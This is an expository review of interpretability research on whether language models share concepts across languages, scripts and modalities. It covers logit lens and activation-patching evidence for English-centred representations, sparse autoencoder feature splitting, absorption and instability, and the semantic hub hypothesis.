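Most of the words that appeared in English were nouns and verbs. In a French sentence about a boat, Llama's middle layers favoured "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" did not pass through English equivalents. This counts against the strongest version of the view, because a model that translated whole sentences would need English grammar words too.

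The lens only reads activations, so Schut and colleagues also changed them. To steer a model towards a topic, they subtracted its activations on other sentences from its activations on sentences about that topic, and added the resulting vector to its activations while it was writing. Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that the model picks its content words in English. But English vectors could also be less noisy, since the models have learned from far more English text.

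Another of their experiments fits the weaker version better. They gave the models the same question about a capital city in two languages and mixed the two activations. If the English activation is "Ottawa" plus "English" and the Dutch one is "Ottawa" plus "Dutch", a mixture in proportions α and 1 − α is

Ottawa + α Dutch + (1 − α) English

If two languages share the representation of a fact, mixing their representations should leave the fact at full strength and mix only the language. Accuracy on the mixtures generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, as this predicts, and the models tended to answer in English. So the two languages seem to share the fact, with English as the default for expressing it.

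The centre need not be English, though. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to three models of similar size as they translated from English into Chinese. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until the final layers. In a version of Llama-2 with extensive further training on Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. Aya-23 activated several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, but English was still the strongest. English and Chinese would both be expected to appear because they were part of the task. The differences between the models are more informative, because all three did the same task.

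### Why two probes give different answers

Most of this evidence depends on the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether other methods produce the same result on the same activations. It compares up to 12 models in up to 27 languages.

The logit lens is a decoding probe, which identifies a language from the words that an activation favours. For open-ended text, the researchers let the model write a short continuation from a middle layer and ran a language classifier on the result. A geometric probe measures which language's texts produce similar activations. For each layer, the researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations from up to 100 texts in each language. The probability that an activation h belongs to language ℓ is then

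q(ℓ) = p(h | ℓ) / Σ p(h | ℓ′)

where p(h | ℓ) is the density of language ℓ's distribution at h, and the sum runs over all the candidate languages.

In the toy example, the geometric probe could use the third coordinate, which the lens does not use. An activation from a French text might therefore lie among other French activations and still decode to an English word, even with both probes working correctly.

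Bayazit and colleagues found that, on exam questions in ten languages other than English, the raw logit lens gave English substantially more probability than the geometric probe did. The gap was clearest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1, between half and three quarters of the way through the layers. In those layers, the lens still strongly favoured English, while the geometric probe already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the base models, both probes gave English little weight.

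The size of the disagreement depends on the model and the layer. The researchers also followed Apertus and the mostly English OLMo-2 through training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Throughout, the two probes chose the same language on only a small share of prompts, especially in Apertus.

Even two decoding probes can disagree. The tuned lens, which adds a small correction at each layer trained to predict the model's final activation, moved probability from English to the language of the task. This is weak evidence against an English stage, because a probe trained to predict a French answer will tend to turn English intermediate states into French ones. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

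The geometric probe may be detecting a language's script or the way its words split into tokens. Bayazit and colleagues found similar results for science, social science and humanities questions, which makes it less likely that the probe was tracking the topic but doesn't address the script and token problem. They also point out that neither probe can be checked against a known right answer. The lens results show that English words are often the easiest to read out of the middle layers, but interventions are needed to find out whether the model depends on them.

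### When the output language and the content become available

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened on translation, starting with Gemma-3-4B. They took passages that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the activation on the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from a successful prompt about a different passage. The activation supplies something general, such as the output language, if both copies have the same effect, and supplies the content if only the matching copy helps.

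When the successful prompt asked for English, copying had almost no effect before layer 15 of 34. The output switched to English between layers 15 and 16. Its similarity to the correct English translation, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the matching passage and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a different one. Whether the passage matched made no measurable difference until layer 17. Content also began to matter at layer 17 in a multiple-choice reading test. Accuracy with the matching passage rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a different passage stayed near the 25% expected by chance.

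Signals for particular languages other than English mostly came later, at layers 22 to 24, and often had little effect. Copying changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases, but from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in only 12%. Two other models had the same order:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Other specific language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
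| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the switch was more gradual, and the choice of passage already made a small difference when it occurred.

This order does not fit well with the strong version of the view. A model that translated the passage into English would need the passage's content first, but here the English signal comes before the content and is the same for every passage. However, the researchers changed only the last token, and the content may already be present on earlier ones. The prompts that produced the early switch also asked for English. So the experiment shows that a signal to write English is available earlier than signals for most other languages, but not that a model has to go through English to write Chinese.

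Research that looks only at sparse autoencoder features could find many shared concepts but miss the bias towards English. In the same study, copying whole activations put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. Adding and removing the autoencoder features that seemed responsible left the figure at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention, though a different dictionary of features might do better.

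### English as the default output

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, English also seems to be the default for output, even though the model's concept features look language-independent. In Anthropic's study of the antonym circuit, the multilingual "say large" features often had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model relied more on additional features specific to that word and language.

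Unexpectedly, the features that respond to an English quotation mark had only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English answer. Instead, they suppressed other features that would have made the English word less likely and a foreign one more likely. English is thus partly a default that the model uses when nothing pushes it towards another language.

### Training a model without English

If models share concepts only because they route everything through English, a model that has never seen English should not develop a shared space. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in the latest version of *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text. They trained one more model on equal parts of the other four languages. All the models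 used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the five languages, so that differences between models would come from the training text.

For each feature, they calculated what share p of the text sequences that activated it came from each language, and combined the shares into a score:

H = −Σ p log p / log 5

A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all five languages, 0.43 if it fires equally often in only two, and 0 if it fires in only one.

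In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the proportion of English. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B also had it, but models with only four layers did not. Sharing therefore doesn't require English or any other dominant language. But the score doesn't measure where the space is centred. A feature that fires equally often in five languages scores 1 even if its direction is much closer to the English word than to the words in the other languages.

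Harrasse and colleagues report some evidence about whether the shared space is centred on English. As the proportion of English in training rose from 20% to 90%, the overlap between features specific to other languages and those specific to English rose from about 77% to 84%. These figures are hard to interpret because they count a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to both French and English only if each language accounted for exactly half of those sequences, so overlaps this large should be practically impossible. Either they used another definition to calculate the overlap or the figures measure something else.

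The dominant language also had fewer features that fire on a large share of its tokens, which fits better with the evidence from Claude. One would expect this if the model needs less machinery to stay in its default language. English kept an advantage even in models trained on equal amounts of each language. Harrasse and colleagues trace part of this advantage to the tokenizer, which still splits many Arabic words into fragments that the first layers have to reassemble.

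### Agents that translate into English first

AI agents, which carry out tasks in steps and can call tools, often visibly use English as an intermediate language. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave eight models the same tasks in 41 languages and recorded 2.38 million runs. On all five public benchmarks they adapted, the models that followed the required format used the "Translate" tool more than any other. Their written reasoning was about 99% unaccented Latin characters, even when the prompt was in a script such as Devanagari or Tamil.

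The researchers then removed the Translate tool or required models to use it first, and measured how closely a model's steps in one language matched its steps in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the tool at first seemed to make all four models more consistent. But it also made the runs shorter, and short runs match more easily. The table gives the effects after two different corrections for length:

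| Model | Non-English runs that began with Translate | Effect of removing it | Effect of requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | −0.023 / +0.066 | −0.011 / −0.012 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | −0.051 / +0.012 | +0.024 / +0.015 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | −0.043 / −0.035 | +0.064 / +0.067 |
| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.002 / +0.006 | +0.011 / +0.019 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that removing translation harms consistency in the three models that use it most. For each of those models, both corrections pointed to harm on four of the six benchmarks, compared with one for Sarvam. Overall, though, the two corrections agree on harm only for Gemma, so this evidence is moderate. The results of requiring translation are more convincing because the researchers predicted, before testing two of the models, that those that seldom translated first would gain most. Requiring translation helped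 on five benchmarks each for Sarvam and Gemma, three for Llama-4 and two for Qwen3.

Instructions also did little to change this habit. When told to reason in the language of the task, Gemma used a non-Latin script in 0.79% of the relevant runs and Sarvam in 0.08%. With random sampling switched off, the four models kept only 71% to 73% of their usual consistency when the language changed. A safeguard tested on an agent's steps in English may therefore not cover what the agent does in Hindi.

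This evidence concerns what models write, not their activations. A model with language-neutral concepts could still write its plans in English because it learned to plan from English examples. The tools were also only symbolic, so a call to Translate never returned a translation.

### English word boundaries in other languages

The difference between the two versions of the view matters most for concepts that languages divide up differently. English distinguishes "safety" from "security", for example, while German commonly uses "Sicherheit" for both. A model that translated German into English would have to choose one, and its answer could depend on a distinction that the German writer never made. When English has one word and another language has two, the model can lose a distinction that the writer did make. The model could also apply an English idea of fairness or respect to people who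 define it differently, and words for consent may differ in similar ways.

Under the weaker version of this view, a concept may have the same boundaries as the English word nearest to it, but it need not. The logit lens would return the same English word in either case.

Models' writing shows some sign of the problem. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) describes models whose output in other languages reflects English grammar or word senses. But other evidence suggests that models treat social concepts differently in different languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same model's completions in English and Swahili differed in meaning, sentiment and rate of stereotyping. The study concludes that a model builds its representation of "a refugee" from the patterns of each language's texts rather than retrieving one neutral concept.

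That conclusion goes further than the results, which concern the models' output. A single refugee concept, English-centred or not, could produce the same differences by combining with features specific to English or Swahili. But if the models simply used the English concept in Swahili, one would expect the stereotypes to appear there too, and they largely did not.

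## The view that concepts are fragmented by script, context and dictionary size

On this view, a model has no single feature for a concept such as consent. What looks like one feature in one experiment splits into several when researchers change the alphabet, the topic or the size of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. One argument for this view is that the model's internal units seem to respond to the form of a text as much as to its meaning. Another is that sparse autoencoders divide up the same concept differently depending on the autoencoder's size, and even on the random numbers that start its training. If both arguments are right, "the consent feature" is only an entry in one autoencoder's dictionary.

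### Units tied to a script

People usually write Hindi in Devanagari script, but many also type it in Latin letters. A model with units for Hindi as a language should use them for both scripts. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this in four Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models the same sentences in their usual script and in Latin letters, converted by a program, for languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean. The units they studied were the neurons in the MLP layers and the features of sparse autoencoders trained on those layers.

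They first selected units with low entropy, which fire mainly in one or a few languages, separately for each version of the text. The entropy score was similar to the one in Harrasse and colleagues' experiment.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the units selected for text in its usual script and in Latin letters typically had an overlap score below 0.3. The units selected for Latin-letter text, such as romanized Hindi, also had almost nothing in common with those selected for English. Even removing the accents from the Latin version replaced many of the selected units. Some separation is unavoidable in the first layers because the two versions consist of different tokens, but it persisted well beyond them. Among neurons, the overlap peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, and among features it stayed low throughout. The larger models showed the same separation even though they could translate romanized text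 fairly well, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain it. Shuffling the words of each sentence, by contrast, left most of the selected units unchanged.

The researchers also set the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that were selected for Hindi only when it was written in Devanagari to their average values on English text, and the model switched to fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons selected in both scripts changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, by only about 5%.

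However, the selection rules exclude most of the units that matter for concepts. A unit that responds to the same meaning in every language has high entropy, so the rules exclude it. A sparse autoencoder feature also had to fire in at least 98% of the sentences in some language. A feature for consent fires only in the few sentences about consent, so it would fail that test in every language. The experiment therefore shows that the units that mark a language are tied to its script, but it doesn't show whether concepts are. Verma and colleagues write that language-neutral components exist alongside the script-specific ones. The neurons selected in both scripts also carried the most information about a language's family and grammar.

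### The same sentence in two alphabets

Converting a text to Latin letters can also remove information. Many Chinese characters have the same pronunciation, for instance, and the Latin spelling doesn't distinguish them. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers use Latin and Cyrillic alphabets interchangeably, and converting one to the other loses no information. The same word still breaks into completely different tokens in each alphabet.

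In the Serbian experiment, Karne took 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and recorded every feature that fired on the last token, at three or four layers of five Gemma-3 models. On average, the same sentence in the two alphabets had an overlap score of 0.58, about twice the score for unrelated sentences. The average hides a strong effect of model size:

| Model size | Same sentence, other alphabet | Paraphrase, same alphabet (Latin / Cyrillic) | Unrelated sentence, other alphabet |
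|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing the alphabet alters the features less than rewording the sentence does. This holds for the models with at least 4 billion parameters, but in the two smaller models the alphabet mattered at least as much as the wording. Even in the largest model, about a third of the features that fired on either version of a sentence fired on only one of them.

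The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things:

| | Verma and colleagues | Karne |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 1 to 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion |
| Where they looked | MLP layers at every depth | Three or four layers per model |
| Units they compared | Only those selective for a language | Every active feature |
| Text | A whole set of sentences | The last token of each sentence |
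| Change of script | Conversion by a program | Two alphabets in everyday use |

The results probably differ mainly because the studies chose different units. Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 75 features in each alphabet, and 55 of them are the same. Then 95 features fire on at least one version, and the overlap score is 55/95 = 0.58. The other 20 features in each alphabet might all be specific to that alphabet. A researcher who selected only those features would get a score of 0 from the same model and sentence.

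So the results don't really conflict, but the Serbian result may not extend to other languages. A Gemma model was probably trained on plenty of Serbian in both alphabets, whereas Hindi romanized by a program may be spelled differently from what people type. Counting all active features on romanized Hindi would be a more direct test. Karne also ran no interventions, so the features common to the two alphabets may not have the same causal role in both.

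### Features tied to a language

Verma and colleagues' units were selective for a language but depended on its script. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features that mark the language itself. They started with 100 sentences in a language and kept the features that fired in every one. They then discarded those that also fired on every string of random tokens, since such features probably respond to things like punctuation. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language. Deleting the top two made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on other languages.

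English was the exception. It had fewer features, and deleting them had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that information specific to English is mixed with general concepts, which would fit the view that the shared space is centred on English.

Finding only a handful of features that mark each language does not show that concepts are shared across languages. The method would miss a feature for bridges in French, because that feature would not fire in all 100 sentences. A model could therefore have five features that mark French and thousands of concepts that exist only in French.

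Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* sorts all 16,384 features of a dictionary trained on one late layer of Tiny Aya, a small model built for more than 70 languages. About 76% of the features fired broadly across languages and scripts, 6% fired mostly in one script, 1.4% fired mostly in one language, and the rest were mixed. Script-specific features therefore outnumbered language-specific ones by about four to one, which agrees with the finding that script matters more than language.

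These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. An average Irish token activated about 645 features and an average Gujarati token about 90, a gap Cohere Labs cannot yet explain. In the first count, Irish therefore accounted for 752 of the 941 "language-specific" features. After a correction that gave every language equal weight, it still accounted for 93 of 226. The same imbalance would distort overlap scores, since average Irish and Gujarati tokens could score at most 90/645 = 0.14.

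The 76% is not the proportion of concepts that languages share either. Some of those features may track punctuation or numbers. A dictionary of 16,384 features trained on 61 languages also has only about 270 features per language, so each language could hardly have its own copy of every concept. A larger dictionary might have contained more features tied to one language.

### Feature splitting

The effect of dictionary size is clearest in three dictionaries for the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. Two texts about different sides of the city could therefore activate the same feature in the smallest dictionary and different ones in the largest. A researcher who deleted one San Francisco feature from the largest dictionary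 would leave ten others in place.

This is feature splitting, and the sparsity penalty encourages it for the same reason it favoured the combined "bridge in French" feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Many newer sparse autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can fire. This limit also favours combined features, because using one leaves room for another feature to fire.

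The usual reply is that the pieces of a split feature stay close together. The eleven San Francisco features have directions similar to the original one. The coloured shapes show what this means. If blue, square, circle and triangle are perpendicular directions of length 1, the three blue features are

(blue + square)/√2, (blue + circle)/√2, (blue + triangle)/√2

Any two of the three directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the blue component. Splitting has left the dictionary without a feature for blue, but blue is still present in the activations, and the average of the three directions has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the blue direction.

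This is a good reply, but similar directions don't always belong to one concept. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and, further away, features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. These are separate places, so their features aren't pieces of one split feature. Closeness shows that two features are related, but other evidence is needed to show that they are parts of the same concept.

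Larger dictionaries also contain features that did not come from splitting. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco feature, and nothing in that part of the smallest dictionary corresponded to them. Rare concepts tend to appear only in large dictionaries. As a rough rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

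Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. The model must represent the missing boroughs some other way, perhaps by combining broader features. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a "large non-capital city" feature and an "in New York state" feature would together identify New York City. So the model may still represent a rare kind of consent even when a dictionary has no feature for it.

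### Feature absorption

In splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. In absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing in some cases it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with the letter L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general feature should fire on "lion" too, but the specific feature may prevent it.

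The sparsity penalty explains why. Let u be the direction for "starts with L", v the direction for everything else about lions, and w the direction for everything else about lamps, all perpendicular and of length 1. The activation is u + v on "lion" and u + w on "lamp". If the "starts with L" feature and the lion feature both fire on "lion" with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. But the dictionary can change the lion feature's direction to (u + v)/√2. The lion feature then rebuilds the whole activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ, and the "starts with L" feature doesn't need to fire on "lion".

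The dictionary can do this with the simple detectors that it has. If the general feature detects u − v, it gets

- on "lamp": (u − v) · (u + w) = 1
- on "lion": (u − v) · (u + v) = 0

So it fires on "lamp" but not on "lion", while a lion detector of √2 v does the opposite. The dictionary reconstructs both activations as well as before. Because it already had both features, absorption doesn't require a larger dictionary.

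The result is a feature for "starts with L, except lion". A researcher who looks only at its strongest examples will see words that start with L and may never notice the exception. The same could happen to a general consent feature if the dictionary also has a feature for surgical consent. The general feature would fire on contracts and cookie banners but not on surgical forms, so surgical consent would look like a separate concept when measured by an overlap score. The consent direction would still be present in the activations on surgical forms, as u is present on "lion".

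Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, report that Dorrell recently derived both splitting and absorption mathematically from this kind of penalty. If so, training on more text should not reliably fix these problems. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it didn't when they trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The dictionaries trained on less text often had less absorption than the one trained on the most.

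A different design, the nested or Matryoshka dictionary, may work better. It learns several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next, and each has to rebuild the activation on its own. According to Costa and Tolooshams, it is meant to remedy absorption.

In the lion example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with L" feature but not the lion feature. If the general feature fires on "lion", the copy lacks only v, and the squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the copy lacks both u and v, and the error is 2. Training therefore favors firing on "lion", unless the penalty is very heavy, and the larger dictionary can add the lion feature beside the general one. This protects a general feature only if it ends up in a smaller dictionary than the specific one, so two features that enter at the same level can still absorb each other's cases.

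### Incomplete lists and divisible features

Splitting and absorption would matter less if there were a correct dictionary size. Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could provide what they call canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They tested for completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the model's activations, it supplies missing information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice.

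Their smallest dictionary for the language model GPT-2 had 768 features, and the next had 1,536. In the larger one, 657 features had no close match in the smaller. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and on text where it fired, the smaller dictionary reconstructed the model's activations noticeably less accurately. So the smaller dictionary had missed some things entirely rather than covering them with broader features.

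To test whether features can be broken down, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a larger GPT-2 dictionary, which had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and approximated each of those directions using about four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

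This is decent evidence that many features are combinations. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" would also describe Max Planck, so whatever is unique to Einstein may be in the remaining 45%. The pieces also come from another sparse autoencoder, which has its own size and is also rewarded in training for combining things, so there is no more reason to treat them as basic units than the original features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

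### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a dictionary were a faithful list of a model's features, training it twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a single partner in the other, choosing the matches that maximized overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if its detector and its direction were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

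For Pythia-160M, a small model, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, compared with only 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Training more dictionaries slowly raised the share of features that appeared in at least one other dictionary. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One fired on "the" and other common words in formal legal language, such as disclaimers and licence terms, and its description predicted very accurately where it would fire. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher studying legal consent could therefore find a useful feature in one dictionary that has no close match in another.

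Dictionaries shared more features when they were smaller, were trained for longer, or used the older design with a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries with this design found that they shared more than 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement between dictionaries, because longer training makes absorption worse but reduces the disagreement.

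Ghosh and colleagues also found that dictionaries need much more training data to agree with each other than to reconstruct the model's activations well. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, they compared each dictionary with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference's at the smaller sizes. Part of the instability may therefore come from too little training. But their mathematical result guarantees agreement only if there is a single best dictionary. If several are equally good, no amount of data will determine which one training produces.

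Several dictionaries can be equally good at describing the same set of activations, in the way that a map can have different grids. Take three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second dictionary might instead use

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

These are also perpendicular and cover the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the two dictionaries would have no features in common by Paulo and Belrose's standard.

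There is some evidence for this. Ghosh and colleagues summarise a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carry little information and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. This would mean that different runs divide the same subspaces into features in partly arbitrary ways. Features that recur also tend to be easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that the more of their nine dictionaries a feature appeared in, the better its description predicted, on average, where it would fire.

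### One dictionary for several models

A single dictionary can work for several models, even though dictionaries for one model can disagree this much. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own detectors and directions, but a feature with a given number was meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary accounted for 96.6% as much of the variance as separate dictionaries did. Even when each model chose its active features alone, the strengths of the shared features were 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of features trained separately and matched afterwards.

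This is evidence against the most extreme form of fragmentation, in which features exist only in one dictionary for one model. However, the training directly rewarded agreement between models. Half of the time, it selected the active features jointly across all four models and required those features to reconstruct each model's activation from every other model's. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for these models. Another run could produce a different dictionary that works equally well for all four.

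Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translated the activations of five models into one common space and used a single dictionary there. One set of probes, trained on four of the models, worked almost as well on the fifth, although the probe for bias did noticeably worse. But the researchers had first screened the models for compatibility by testing how well a simple map could match each model's activations to Llama's. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and those they rejected scored at most 5%. So some models have much in common, but a few of the candidates seem to have had very little in common with Llama, at least under such a simple map.

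### What splitting shows about the model

A sparse autoencoder receives only the model's activations, so its dictionary cannot respond differently to a surgical form and a contract that produce the same activation. If a dictionary has separate features for surgical and contractual consent, the model must therefore distinguish the two in some way. This does not show that the model has two concepts of consent, because the surrounding words about hospitals or payments would make the activations differ even if it had only one.

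We learn much less about the model from the number of pieces. The eleven San Francisco features come from a dictionary of 34 million features, and a different size or another training run might have produced five or twenty. Whether a general feature survives alongside the specific ones depends partly on whether the dictionary is nested. The dictionary doesn't change Claude's computation, because the next layer receives the activation itself, whatever features the dictionary assigns to it. If surgical and contractual consent share a direction, later layers can use it even when no feature in the dictionary points along it. A better test than counting features is to change the activation along that direction and see whether the model's output changes in both contexts.

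A concept may also correspond to several features together. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a feature of the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. One such boundary can isolate a concept only if all its examples lie on one side and everything else on the other. If other cases surround the concept on several sides, isolating it takes several boundaries, and the concept is the region where all those features fire at once. They add that splitting cannot always separate a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one, because their examples may be too mixed together.

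The script results are harder to attribute to the tool, because Verma and colleagues found the separation between Devanagari and Latin letters in the model's own neurons as well as in dictionary features. Changing some of those neurons changed the language the model wrote in.

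## Whether sharing extends to images and sound

A translation and its original are both text, but a model receives a photograph as pixels and a recording as a waveform. If a model uses the same "dog" feature for the word, a photo and a bark, that feature can't depend on any script or language. But a model could also connect the three by turning images and sounds into something like captions in its early layers and then processing those as text.

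The two accounts differ on what happens to detail. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and a transcript leaves out the tone of voice. If a model works from something like a caption or transcript, its later layers should lack the omitted details and show effects of the wording, such as confusion between two meanings of one word. The logit lens can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because it returns words no matter what the activation represents.

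The design of the model also matters. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a dual encoder. It has one network for images and another for text, trained to place each image close to its caption in a shared space. LLaVA instead generates text. It passes an image through CLIP's image encoder, converts the output into "image tokens", and feeds these to a language model along with the question. Researchers also compare models trained only on images with models trained only on text.

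### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings near one another, whether they are sentences, code, pictures or sounds. The name comes from the hub-and-spoke model in neuroscience, in which separate brain regions (the spokes) handle sight, hearing and the other senses, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines their information and stores meanings. Wu and colleagues suggest that brains and language models might both use a hub because both have limited resources.

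The basic claim concerns relative similarity. For an image x, its caption y and an unrelated caption u, it predicts

sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(u))

where h is the activation at a middle layer and sim is cosine similarity. Wu and colleagues add that the training data's dominant language anchors this space, so the logit lens should return mostly English words from a mostly English model. That extends the English-centred view from foreign languages to pictures and sounds.

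"The Semantic Hub Hypothesis" tested two models, LLaVA and Chameleon, on 1,000 photographs with captions. In both models, the internal representations of pictures were closer to those of their own captions than to those of other captions. Chameleon is the more convincing case, because LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The paper found the same pattern in SALMONN, a model that takes audio and text, using 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking". When LLaVA was given plain red, green, blue and black images, the right colour word ranked first in the logit lens for just over 20% of the image patches at the best layer.

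To test whether the models use this space, Wu and colleagues used English words to change the models' activations. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours, say red and blue, and replaced the activations of the red patches with a direction for "green" minus "red", taken from the model's output vocabulary. Then they asked it which two colours were in the image. An answer counted as a success only if it named both green and blue, because an edit that simply made the model more likely to write "green" could also have stopped it from naming blue. The success rate depended on the layer and reached more than 80%.

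In an experiment on SALMONN, researchers played an animal sound, pushed the activations from that animal's name towards another animal's, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Pushing a mammal towards a non-mammal made "no" more likely, and the reverse edit made "yes" more likely. Repeating the new animal's name would not answer the question, so the model had to draw a conclusion from the new animal. A similar experiment with arithmetic used English number words. Given "4=1+", the edited model wrote "2" instead of "3" and then added "+1" to make the sum correct. At the best edit strength, this happened in more than 90% of cases.

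These edits show that later layers can use a word's direction when it appears where a picture or sound should be, but not that a picture normally produces that direction. A model that captions its inputs would respond the same way, since putting "green" into the image patches amounts to editing the caption. Wu and colleagues consider the related objection that the colour edit is just a prompt made of half words and half picture, and reply that Chameleon never processes half an image in training.

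### Text features that fire on pictures

Research on single units that respond to both pictures and words goes back to 2021, when Goh and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP. Some responded to photographs of a subject, drawings of it and its written name. However, these neurons were in CLIP's image encoder, so the written name was a picture of text.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that some features in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on both text and images of the same concept, even though they had trained their dictionaries only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which also fires in several languages, was the top feature for a photo of the bridge after they removed features that also fired on a photo of Taylor Swift. They needed this filter because some features fired strongly on many images regardless of content. Since the dictionary was never fitted to images, the link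 between the photo and the text must have come from Claude's own activations. But these were selected examples, and the researchers did not test how often such features fire on the right images and not on the wrong ones.

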